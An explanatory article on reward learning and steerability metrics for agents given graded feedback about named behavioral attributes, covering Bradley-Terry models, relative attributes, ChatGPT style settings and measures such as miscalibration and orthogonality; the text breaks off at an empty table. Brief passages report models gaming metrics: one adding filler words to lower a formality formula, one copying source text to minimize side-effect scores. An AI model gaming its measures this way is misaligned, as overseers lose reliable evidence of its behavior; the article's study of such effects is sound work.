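# Training agents on graded comparative feedback about named behavioral attributes

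## Named attributes, graded feedback and binary preference pairs

Graded comparative feedback tells an AI agent how to change a named attribute of its behavior, as in "less aggressive" or "slightly more concise". The agent may be a simulated robot, a driving program or a chatbot. An attribute is a nameable property of behavior that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, such as speed or formality. In a simpler and more common kind of feedback, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Researchers who work with attributes want to know whether the richer, graded feedback makes an agent more steerable, so that a user can bring its behavior close to any combination of attribute levels within some range.

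Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, give the example of a household robot that walks around at night while people sleep. Its owner wants it to walk more softly and take smaller steps. Suppose she watches two clips, one (A) in which the robot sets its feet down gently but takes long strides, and another (B) in which it takes short steps but stamps. If she picks A, the training data record only that A is better. An owner who likes long strides, or who noticed that the robot held its torso straighter in A, would produce the same label. If she picks B, the data don't reflect her wish for quiet at all. Two outputs labeled only by which one is better form an overall pair. If she saw only clip B, she could instead ask the robot to walk more softly, which would name both the attribute and the direction in which to change it.

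### Reward learning from overall pairs

Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents on overall pairs with a procedure that later researchers have reused many times. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides it into four phases that repeat:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first at random, and a program stores short segments of what it did.
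2. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares two segments and picks the better one. In the 2017 work people could also call the two equally good, or decline to compare them.
3. The program fits a reward function, usually a neural network, which assigns a number to each moment of behavior.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so that it collects more of this learned reward.

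The third phase needs some link between choices and numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analyzing paired comparisons. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the rewards over clip A, and $R_B$ the sum over clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

If clip A scores 2.0 and clip B scores 1.0, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

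Fitting the reward function means adjusting the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so the less expected answer changes the scores more. A verdict of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people could not compare.

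The formula has stayed in use while much around it has changed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) deals with agents that learn entirely from recorded behavior, and it still uses Bradley-Terry as the common link between preferences and rewards. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, judges the behavior of a simulated robot arm. That paper also tries ranked lists instead of pairs, because there are too many pairs to label them all. A set of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 pairs. A ranked list orders more clips per question but, like a pair, doesn't include the reason for the order.

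Guan and colleagues object that a preference between two overall behaviors doesn't include the reason for it. Such preferences suit tacit knowledge, as when people can recognize a good gait but can't write a formula for it. A reward written by hand leaves out that tacit knowledge. For example, the standard reward for a simulated humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of benchmark tasks, combines explicit factors such as speed and control force, and an agent that maximizes it runs at the specified speed but moves unnaturally. Most users, they argue, can't specify natural walking but can ask for smaller steps. Collecting only overall preferences from these users loses the information they could have put into words.

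A choice between two clips can reflect any preference, including one the person can't name, but attribute feedback is limited to the attributes the system has learned. If the owner dislikes the robot's gait because it looks menacing, and the system has learned only softness and step size, she has to approximate her complaint with those two or go back to choosing between clips.

### What each form of feedback contains

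Several other forms of feedback fall between a bare choice and "slightly more softly". They differ in whether they name an attribute, whether they give a direction of change, and whether they give its size.

| Form | Example | What is named | Direction of change | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pair | "Clip A is better than clip B" | Nothing | None | None |
| Attribute comparison | "The robot walks more softly in A than in B" | One attribute | None; it puts two outputs in order without asking for anything | None |
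| Directional feedback | "Walk more softly" | One or more attributes | Up or down from the present behavior | None |
| Graded feedback | "Walk slightly more softly", or "make softness 4 out of 5" | One or more attributes | Up or down; with a target level, it depends on where the behavior stands now | A word of degree or a level on a scale |
| Absolute rating | "7 out of 10" for clip A | Nothing, unless the rating is for a single attribute | None | A level for the present output, but no size of change |

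The word "more" describes a difference between two clips in an attribute comparison (second row) but expresses a wish in directional feedback (third row). Two people who want opposite things from a robot can agree that it walks more softly in clip A, so one set of attribute comparisons can serve users with different tastes. An overall preference pair from one of these two people could mislead a system meant to serve the other.

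A study that compares overall preference pairs with requests like "slightly more softly" changes three aspects of the feedback at once, because the requests name an attribute, give a direction and indicate the size of the change. If the requests work better, the naming alone might explain it. An experimenter could isolate the effect of size by comparing "more softly" with "slightly more softly" and keeping everything else the same. Testing the effect of naming could involve keeping the pair of clips and asking people to add which attribute decided their choice.

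### Labels from builders and corrections from users

Guan and colleagues' 2022 paper is the founding work on attributes of behavior. By the definitions in the table, its feedback is directional but not graded. A user who is dissatisfied with a clip names an attribute and chooses "increase" or "decrease", but cannot specify by how much.

The system works out the grade from repeated corrections, so the user doesn't have to give a number. In the main version of the method, the system starts halfway between the lowest and highest strengths of the attribute in its recorded behavior and shows the user behavior of that strength. If the user asks for more, the system rules out the lower half and moves to the middle of what remains. On a scale from 0 to 8, it would show 4, then 6 after "more", then 5 after "less", with the search now narrowed to between 4 and 6. With plain halving, however, one mistaken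 reply discards the half that contains the target. In another version, each request moves the behavior by the smallest change that a viewer would notice. The system's builders set the size of that step using examples they picked in advance, and Guan and colleagues concede that judging it is fairly subjective.

The system must be able to measure softness before it can search for a level of it. It learns to do this in an earlier stage, usually from people other than the user. The builders, such as the engineers of a self-driving car or the developers of a virtual character, watch recorded clips and supply attribute comparisons. The system fits the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons, with "shows more softness" in place of "is preferred", and can then give any clip a softness score, called its attribute strength. A target vector represents the user's wishes as a list of desired strengths,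 one per attribute, such as −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size.

A large gap between two clips' scores means that labelers would reliably rank one above the other, not necessarily that the feet land much harder in one. If labelers never disagree about a pair, training with this formula keeps pushing their scores apart, however slight the audible difference. Guan and colleagues limited their totals to between −20 and 20 to keep the numbers stable. A score midway between two clips therefore need not sound midway between them. Halving still works because it uses only the order of the scores. The word "slightly" is harder to handle because a system must convert it into a distance on this scale.

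The division of labor also changes who does the labelling. Guan (2023), in a summary of *Relative Behavioral Attributes* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, contrasts the method with earlier reward learning from human preferences, which did not distinguish builders from end users. In the 2022 experiments, builders labelled roughly 200 clips, and each user then made about ten corrections. Comparing those ten corrections with the hundreds of labels that overall pairs required is fair if many users share the same attributes. It is much less fair for a single user who wants an attribute the system has never learned, since that user may have to supply the comparisons as well.

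### Relative attributes in computer vision

The idea of learning an attribute from comparisons came from work on photographs. Vision researchers had been training programs to mark attributes as present or absent, but many attributes have no natural dividing line. *Testing using Privileged Information by Adapting Features with Statistical Dependence* (2021) gives the example of shoes, which have no clear boundary between sporty and non-sporty, although people can easily pick the sportier of two. Devi Parikh and Kristen Grauman proposed learning from such judgments in their 2011 paper *Relative attributes*. *Deep Relative Attributes* (2015) explains that present-or-absent labels let a program represent that a dog is furry, while relative labels also let it represent that a bunny is furrier than a dog.

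The training data are ordered pairs of images in which people see more of the attribute in the first than in the second. *Thinking Outside the Pool* (2019) formally defines the task as finding a function that gives the first image the higher score in as many pairs as possible. The function can then score a single new image or decide which of two new images shows more of the attribute. According to *Relative Attribute Classification with Deep Rank SVM* (2020), Parikh and Grauman used hand-designed summaries of each image's overall layout and colors. Their ranking method came from Thorsten Joachims, who devised it in 2002 to order web pages by what people clicked on.

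That method penalizes mistakes differently from the Bradley-Terry model. In the 2021 shoe paper's version, the penalty for a pair is the square of max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the score of the image with more of the attribute minus the score of the other. The penalty is 0.36 for a gap of 0.4, 2.25 for a gap of −0.5 (the wrong order), and zero for any gap of 1 or more. Training therefore stops pushing two images' scores apart once the gap reaches 1, while the Bradley-Terry penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Both methods use labels that give only the order of a pair, not how large the visible difference was.

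Parikh and Grauman also tested training an ordinary yes-or-no classifier for the attribute and using its output as a measure of strength. *WhittleSearch* (2015), which applies relative attributes to image search, reports that this did worse than learning to rank. The attribute had the same name in both cases, so the name cannot explain the difference. The comparisons gave the learner information about degree that the yes-or-no labels did not.

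Later vision work replaced the hand-designed summaries with neural networks that learn the image features and the ranking together. The 2022 paper applied the idea to agents, which required two additions. First, the method had to handle some attributes that exist only over time. An observer can judge the size of a step from one moment but needs several to judge softness of movement. Second, an image search can return an existing picture, but an agent has to produce the behavior itself, so Guan and colleagues had to turn attribute scores into a reward that a policy could maximize. They also suggested applying the method to chatbots, with attributes such as how abstractly a text explains a scientific concept, or how casual or formal it sounds.

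### Controls in deployed assistants

Menus of this kind have since reached ordinary users. On December 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users could set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji to more, less or default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, found all four settings still in place in October 2026.

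The settings resemble directional feedback, except that "less" means less than the default, not less than the last reply, so a user who still finds the answers too warm has no lower setting to choose. According to OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the option for more emoji means "slightly more", an amount the user cannot change. The options for less warmth and less enthusiasm include an instruction to keep replies as long and complete as before. Without that instruction, a cooler tone might have a side effect (a change in an attribute the user did not ask to change), such as shorter answers.

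Developers who build on OpenAI's models can adjust verbosity by choosing a level instead of a direction. The company's current developer reference, *Create a model response*, lists the levels as low, medium and high, with medium as the default. A developer who changes the setting from medium to low gives a form of graded feedback by naming a level. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.2* explains that the setting defines a general range for the length of the output, within which the prompt can still steer, and an OpenAI help page adds that it is not a hard limit. The setting also affects more than length, since higher levels bring more structure and inline explanation when the model writes code.

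OpenAI's later guide *Using GPT-5.6* recommends the setting for consistent control across requests and warns that broad instructions such as "Be concise" can make replies too brief. It also calls labels like "friendly" ambiguous and advises developers to describe the writing choices they want, such as when to offer reassurance. An attribute's name can be clear enough for people comparing two replies but too vague as an instruction for writing one.

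None of these controls is evidence about training on graded feedback, because a company can offer "more" and "less" in a menu by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI describes verbosity as operating at that level.

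## How control along each attribute is measured

A measure of steerability has to reflect the direction of a change, its size, and any change in attributes the user did not mention. For example, when a user asks a chatbot to be slightly more formal, the reply can be less formal, far too formal, or suitably formal but twice as long.

Scores also depend on which requests are tested. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter. A test drawn from real chat logs would contain mostly the first kind of request, so a model that cannot handle the second could still score well. Chang and colleagues instead sample targets evenly across each attribute's range. Even sampling fits the idea that a steerable agent can reach any target, but it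 assumes that every combination of levels is possible, and the resulting average does not estimate how satisfied typical users would be. They keep the request for each attribute within its scale, so they never ask for a very informal text to become more informal.

### Number of corrections

One simple measure is the number of corrections a user makes before the behavior is close enough. Guan and colleagues' 2022 experiments took roughly ten corrections per user. This count reflects the user's effort directly, but it depends heavily on what "close enough" means. For example, if an agent always produces exactly the strength the system requests, and the system searches a scale from 0 to 1 by halving the remaining range after each correction, three corrections bring the agent within 0.1 of any target and six bring it within 0.01.

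The count also depends on both the agent's control and the quality of the search, so a better search procedure lowers it even if the agent stays the same. Side effects raise the count only if the user corrects them, and a user who settles for a poor result produces a low count.

### Order, slope and average error

Other measures compare the levels a user requested with the levels the agent produced. Suppose a user requests formality levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 from three imaginary agents:

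| Agent | Levels produced | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Slope | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.1 too high | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Two levels swapped | 0.10, 0.30, 0.61, 0.58, 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The two correlations use only the order of the outputs. Spearman's version compares each output's rank with the rank the user requested. If $d$ is the difference between the two ranks and $n$ is the number of outputs, then, when there are no ties,

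$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the last row, two outputs are each one place out of order, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of outputs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five outputs make ten pairs, and nine of them are in the right order, so the result is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

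The narrow-range agent gets a perfect score on both correlations, even though all its levels are wrong and a user moving the control from one end to the other would hardly notice a difference. The swapped agent has the smallest average error but the worst correlations.

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) uses Spearman's correlation to test prompts that ask for a style at one of five levels, from 0 to 4. For each starting text, a model writes one output per level, and a second language model compares the outputs in pairs. The researchers turn these comparisons into a ranking, correlate it with the requested levels, and average the correlations over all the starting texts. They then add a second attribute, either holding its requested level constant across the five outputs or choosing it at random for each one. If the outputs follow the requested order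 of humor when the requested persuasiveness is constant but not when it varies, the persuasiveness setting is interfering with control of humor. The correlation does not measure how much persuasiveness changes when a user asks only for humor.

Rank correlation uses only order, which suits strengths learned from attribute comparisons because they are reliable mainly as an ordering. But it cannot test graded feedback, because "slightly" and "much" differ in size, not direction.

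Rank correlation also stops distinguishing between methods once they all get the order right. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train a language model that takes a weight for each of two objectives, such as humor and helpfulness. They check whether the balance between the two reward scores follows the order of the weights. Kendall's correlation averages 1.00 for their method and a second one, and 0.98 for a third. The same three methods score 12.2, 7.9 and 7.5 on hypervolume, which measures how large a region of reward combinations the outputs match or beat. Hypervolume doesn't measure how closely the outputs follow the weights, so it can't show which method gives better control. A perfect correlation is also weaker evidence when few weightings are tested. The second method ran at only five, where random ordering gives a perfect correlation, in one direction or the other,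 once in 60 tries. With the eleven weightings He and colleagues used for their own method, that falls to about once in 20 million.

The slope of a fitted line shows how much an attribute changes with its setting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, tested sliders for writing styles, each with settings from 1 to 7. A language model rated the intensity of each style on the same scale, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings against the settings. A slope of 1 means that each step on the slider raises the rated intensity by one point. The slope averaged 0.61 with their method and 0.32 when they wrote the number into the prompt. They also report the average distance of the slopes from 1, since a slope of 1.5 is as badly calibrated as one of 0.5.

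An agent can have a slope of 1 and still show the wrong level of an attribute at every setting, as the second agent in the table does. The slope also doesn't show where the response curves. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the slider set a multiplier on the style's influence over each next word, from −10 at setting 1 to 10 at setting 7. The effect stopped growing at a multiplier of about 3.33, which is setting 5, so the top three settings had nearly the same effect. Zhang and colleagues then gave users a slider that covers only multipliers from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.5 instead of 3.33, so the test's slope of 0.61 does not describe it. Averaging over styles also hides differences between them. With another judge, the slope was 0.99 for "tense" and −0.08 for "generous".

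Mean absolute error is the average distance between requested and produced levels, regardless of direction. It can make an agent that ignores requests look better than it is. An agent that always produced 0.5, for example, would have an error of 0.24 on the five requests above, slightly lower than the narrow-range agent's.

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, turn this error into a curve. Their system plans the movements of simulated walking robots to match a target vector. In each trial they choose a starting position, a target vector and a list of the attributes that count, let the robot move, and calculate the mean absolute error. The curve shows the share of trials with an error below each possible threshold, and the area under it is the final score. If the thresholds were on an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, the area would equal one minus the average error. Dong and colleagues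 instead use a logarithmic axis, where 0.01 to 0.1 takes up as much room as 0.1 to 1, so very small errors make a large difference to the area and readers cannot convert it back into an average error. The goal they set for the robot also leaves out attributes that are not on the list, so a robot told only to speed up is not penalized for also crouching.

### Steering error in a space of several attributes

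Chang and colleagues' measure includes the attributes that should stay unchanged. They test language models on rewriting, and treat each text as a point with one coordinate per attribute: reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity, and length. Let $z_0$ be the original text's position, $z^*$ the user's target, and $\hat z$ the rewrite's position. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the target and the rewrite, $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$.

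That one number does not show whether the rewrite went the wrong distance or drifted sideways. To separate the two, write the requested movement as $r = z^* - z_0$ and the actual movement as $m = \hat z - z_0$. The error is then

$$e = z^* - \hat z = r - m$$

Any such error splits into a part that lies along $r$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$e_{\parallel} = \frac{e \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r, \qquad e_{\perp} = e - e_{\parallel}, \qquad \lVert e \rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\perp} \rVert^2$$

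The first part is an error in size and the second is a side effect. Chang and colleagues divide each by a different length:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is the shortfall or excess in movement as a share of the movement the user requested. Orthogonality is the share of the actual movement that was perpendicular to the requested direction.

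For example, a text might score 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the target is 0.7 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 on both.

- The requested movement is (0.4, 0) and the actual movement is (0.3, 0.2), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.2).
- The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2}$, or about 0.22.
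- The rewrite is 0.1 short along the requested direction, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
- It moved 0.2 sideways, and its total movement was $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}$, about 0.36. Orthogonality is 0.2/0.36, or about 0.55.

On the scales Chang and colleagues use, the user wanted to raise the text from about a US grade 6 reading level to grade 10, and the rewrite reached about grade 9 and became noticeably more formal.

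Because of the second division, orthogonality measures the direction of the movement, not the size of the unwanted change. It equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements. A rewrite at (0.7, 0.6) has the same unwanted change in formality as the example, but scores 0.45 instead of 0.55 because it moved further in the requested direction. A rewrite at (0.31, 0.41) barely differs from the original but scores 0.71. A rewrite at (0.2, 0.4) moves directly away from the target, so its orthogonality is 0, while its miscalibration is 1.25.

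In the extreme case, a model copies the source text unchanged, which produces no side effects. Chang and colleagues describe this as a trivial way to minimize orthogonality, and one model they tested did it in 13.2% of prompts. Copying does affect the other two measures. In the example, it would give a miscalibration of 1 and a steering error of 0.4. An evaluator who reports only side effects will therefore favor models that change the text very little.

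Steering error also depends on how the evaluator scales the attributes. Chang and colleagues rescale each attribute so that the middle 95% of their source texts runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.1 is then about one school grade of reading difficulty, or 143 words of length. These two errors count equally in the formula, though a user may consider one worse than the other.

The test prompts use "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. Before calculating the scores, Chang and colleagues sort the requested and actual levels into the same bands. In the worked example, the user wanted a change of 0.4 in reading difficulty and got 0.3. Both fall in the middle band, so the banded score would count the result as correct. This is fair to the model, which received only the words, but it makes the score a coarse measure of whether the change was the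 right size.

Finally, scores on four attributes miss other changes to a text. A model could raise reading difficulty by returning an unrelated passage of dense prose. To catch this, Chang and colleagues had a language model check whether each rewrite was still a version of its source, then reviewed all the rejections and a sample of the acceptances themselves. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures side effects more broadly. It compares a steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts and reports changes in language quality, general capabilities, and safety and reliability. This comparison could detect a model getting worse at following instructions while its length and formality stayed the same, which the attribute scores alone would miss.

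### Rules, judges, learned scores and people

All of these measures need something to assign the levels in the first place. Chang and colleagues chose fixed formulas because anyone can check them, and because errors by a learned scorer could look like errors by the model under test. Their reading-difficulty score is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

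Their formality score counts parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.

A formula gives the same text the same score every time, but that score can differ from a reader's judgment. Chang and colleagues trained one model to minimize steering error, then asked it to make a news text less formal. It added filler, such as "totally" and "like super angry", and the formality score fell by 17.3 points. The filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading-difficulty score from grade 9.9 to 12.6. By the formula, this is a large side effect, but many readers would probably find the chatty version no harder to read.

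As a check, they used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether the original or the rewrite showed more of each attribute. Its judgments agreed with the formulas on 84% of pairs for length, 73% for both formality and reading difficulty, and 67% for vocabulary. Guessing would give about 50%. A word count can hardly be wrong about length, so the disagreement on 16% of those pairs suggests either that the judge makes many mistakes or that "more verbose", the wording in its instructions, does not simply mean longer. The same Llama model wrote the rewrites, so the check was not fully independent.

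Language-model judges can score attributes for which no formula exists, such as humor. One known weakness is position bias, a tendency to favor or disfavor an output because of where it appears. When Labroo and colleagues showed their judge all five outputs in one list, it ranked the first one lowest disproportionately often. They switched to pairs and presented each pair in both orders. If $J(a, b)$ is 1 when the judge picks the first text, 0 when it picks the second and 0.5 for a tie, the score for $a$ over $b$ is

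$$s(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(a,b) + 1 - J(b,a)\big)$$

A judge that always picks the first text gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 1) = 0.5$, a tie. The bias no longer creates a false winner, but the pair contributes no information. The method also requires 20 judgments for five outputs instead of one. Chang and colleagues showed each pair to their judge once, in random order, which evens out the bias across many pairs but leaves it in each individual judgment.

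A judge can also confuse two attributes, and averaging over both orders does not correct this. If it rates polite text as clearer, politeness and clarity will appear to change together, even in a model that controls them separately. Comparison with human ratings can expose this, but the agreement so far is modest. Three of the researchers rated 126 outputs to check Zhang and colleagues' judge, and their agreement with it had a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough to compare averages over thousands of outputs, but not to trust the judge's rating of any single one.

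Control tasks usually rely on a learned attribute-strength model, which can make the measurement circular. In Dong et al.'s system, this model labels the training data, chooses among the robot's candidate plans, and then calculates the error on the result. If it has wrongly learned that swinging the arms makes a gait look human, the robot will learn to swing its arms, the system will choose plans with more swinging, and the final score will be excellent. Dong et al. gave every competing method the same strength model, which makes the comparison fairer but cannot reveal a mistake that all the methods share. He et al. also train against reward models and evaluate with reward-model scores, and they acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Fixed formulas don't remove the problem either. The model that learned to add filler was trained on the same formality formula that later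 scored it.

The remedy is to score the agent with something that wasn't used to train it. Dong and colleagues had the robot perform one attribute at strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, shuffled the three videos, and asked people to put them in order. The 424 evaluators completed 2,160 questionnaires. Like rank correlation, sorting doesn't test whether the differences between strengths are the right size. For speed and torso height, the researchers also read the physical quantities from the simulator and compared them with the targets. This does test size, although they first had to work out from the recorded data which speed each strength stood for. No such quantity exists for how human a gait looks, so human sorting was the only independent check for that attribute.

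## How much a learner can infer from each kind of answer

Every answer takes a person's time, and the usual argument for attribute feedback is that each answer carries more information. Information is measured in bits, and a learner gains one bit when an answer rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Asking which of two behaviors is better overall allows two possible answers, so each answer carries at most 1 bit. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, give this limit as a reason to let people correct robots in words.

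Suppose a user can name any of $k$ attributes, ask for more or less of it, and choose one of $g$ sizes for the change. There are then $2kg$ possible answers, so an answer carries at most $\log_2(2kg)$ bits. With four attributes and no choice of size, there are 8 possible answers and the limit is 3 bits. With three sizes, there are 24 possible answers and the limit is 4.6 bits, with 2 from the attribute, 1 from the direction and 1.6 from the size. By this count, one graded correction can carry as much information as four or five overall pairwise preferences, which carry at most 1 bit each.

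Answers reach these limits only if the learner considers all of them equally likely beforehand. If it assigns a 90% probability to the user asking a fast robot to slow down, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven answers, the limit falls from 3 bits to 0.75. A well-chosen overall comparison of two outputs would carry more information. Unpredictable answers can also be uninformative. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a label can be as random as a coin toss and still carry almost no information about which output is better. For example, a user who presses menu buttons at random is hard to predict, but the learner can infer nothing about what she wants from her answers.

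### Inference from the options a user passed over

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behavior. If $r(c)$ is the reward of the behavior that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks better options, then

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

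With two clips as the options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Corrections fit the same formula. Suppose a robot takes loud, long steps, and its owner can ask for softer, louder, shorter or longer ones. Softer steps are worth 2 to her, shorter steps 1, longer steps −1 and louder steps −2. With $\beta = 1$, she asks for softer steps 70% of the time and shorter ones 26% of the time. Her request for softer steps is therefore evidence that she wants them, and that she wants them more than shorter ones. Hirota and colleagues use this second inference in training by rewarding the requested change above other changes the user could have requested.

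The learner's inference depends on knowing the options the person was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner can be wrong about these options when the person never sees a list. If the owner didn't notice the long strides, the learner cannot conclude that she cares less about them. A menu reduces this risk by fixing the list, though she may not read all of it.

### Sixty-four targets

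A small example shows how much of the advantage comes from the answers themselves. A robot's walk has two attributes, softness and step size, with eight levels each, so there are 64 possible targets. Identifying one takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

Six error-free "more" or "less" answers, three for each attribute, are enough for Guan and colleagues' halving search. The first clip's softness is halfway between levels 4 and 5.

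Six overall pairs also suffice if the learner knows the two attributes and the user prefers whatever lies closer to her target. The learner shows two clips with the same step size and with softness levels of 4 and 5. Step size adds the same amount to both distances, so she picks 5 if her target is 5 or higher and 4 if it is lower. Her choice carries the same information as "more" or "less" at 4.5. For a target with softness 6 and step size 3, the two searches run in parallel:

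| Question | Level shown and reply | Pair shown and choice | Levels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Softness 4.5: "more" | Softness 4 or 5: picks 5 | Softness 5 to 8 |
| 2 | Softness 6.5: "less" | Softness 6 or 7: picks 6 | Softness 5 to 6 |
| 3 | Softness 5.5: "more" | Softness 5 or 6: picks 6 | Softness 6 |
| 4 | Step size 4.5: "less" | Step size 4 or 5: picks 4 | Step size 1 to 4 |
| 5 | Step size 2.5: "more" | Step size 2 or 3: picks 3 | Step size 3 to 4 |
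| 6 | Step size 3.5: "less" | Step size 3 or 4: picks 3 | Step size 3 |

Attribute feedback still has the advantage that the user watches one clip per question instead of two. Words like "slightly" and "much" could also shorten the search to four answers, if "slightly more" than 4.5 always meant level 5, "more" meant 6, and "much more" meant 7 or 8. But if one user's "slightly" covers three levels, a learner that assumes these meanings may discard the level she wants.

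An eye test works like the right-hand search. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) point out in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that a doctor can find a good prescription among millions by asking only "better or worse?" The patient doesn't have to name a property of a lens, because the doctor knows how lenses vary.

If the learner doesn't know how the 64 clips are related, it needs 63 overall pairs to find the user's favorite, because each of the other clips has to lose at least once. Knowing the two attributes reduces the 63 questions to 6, with the same form of feedback. It also reduces the information needed for a complete ranking. Identifying one order of 64 unrelated items takes about 296 bits. If the items are points scattered over two known attributes, and the user ranks them by closeness to her target, Jamieson and Nowak's counting formula gives about 2 million possible orders, or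 21 bits.

Much of the saving from attribute feedback may come from the shared vocabulary, which shrinks the set of hypotheses before the user answers anything. Suppose an experiment gives one learner an attribute-strength model and "more/less" answers, and gives another only overall pairwise comparisons. Any difference between them could come from the vocabulary or from the type of answer. Adding a third learner that receives the attribute-strength model and overall comparisons would separate the two effects. All three should face the same users, and the experimenter should count the builders' labels as well as the time users spend watching clips.

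The learners also need equally good ways of choosing questions. Jamieson and Nowak prove that a learner that picks its questions one by one, skipping any whose answer it can already work out, needs on average a number of pairs proportional to $d \log n$ to rank $n$ items with $d$ attributes. If it picks pairs at random, it needs almost all of them. By their formula, it would need more than 1,400 of the 2,016 possible pairs to have an even chance of finding the order of 64 items with two attributes. An approximate result takes fewer pairs. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) shows that halving the error in locating a target takes about twice as many random pairs, whereas halving the error in the 64-target search takes one more question per attribute.

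### The price of a shared vocabulary

Someone has to supply the vocabulary used in the feedback. Before any user gives feedback, Hirota and colleagues train on pairs of clips with sentences describing how the clips differ. They call the task "doomed" without this kind of information.

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) calculates how pooling people's answers reduces the number each person must give. In its model, each person has their own ideal point, but distance from that point is measured in the same way for everyone, with the same weights on attributes and the same interactions between them. With $d$ attributes, the shared part has $d(d+1)/2$ unknowns and each person adds $d$ more. For four attributes, that is 10 shared unknowns and 4 per person, so a single user would have to give at least 14 answers, while ten users would have to give at least 5 each. These minimums assume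 that each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is to the ideal point than the other, so more answers would be needed if they were only yes or no.

Pooling answers from many people does not remove the need to learn each person's own preferences. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) notes that even when the distance measure is known, the number of pairs needed to locate one person's ideal point grows at least in proportion to the number of attributes.

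### A preferred level, or always more

The 64-target search assumes that the user has a preferred level of softness and dislikes anything beyond it, but other users may always want more. Massimino and Davenport draw the same distinction for recommender systems, where too much of a feature can be as unwelcome as too little. Linear preferences, in which every extra unit of an attribute adds the same amount of reward, are a limiting case of the ideal-point model. If the ideal point is far above the available range, moving closer to it always means more of the attribute.

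Directional feedback gives little information about linear users, whose overall score for a clip is a weighted sum of its attributes. Suppose one user values softness twice as much as speed, and another values speed twice as much as softness. Both would agree to "softer" and to "faster" for any clip. If the robot can walk softly only by slowing down, it needs to learn how much speed each user would give up. Suppose both users choose between a clip with softness 7 and speed 2 and a clip with softness 3 and speed 8. The first user scores these 16 and 14, and the second scores them 11 and 19. They choose different clips, so a single comparison of overall preference is enough to distinguish them.

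| Feedback | User with a preferred level | User who always wants more |
|---|---|---|
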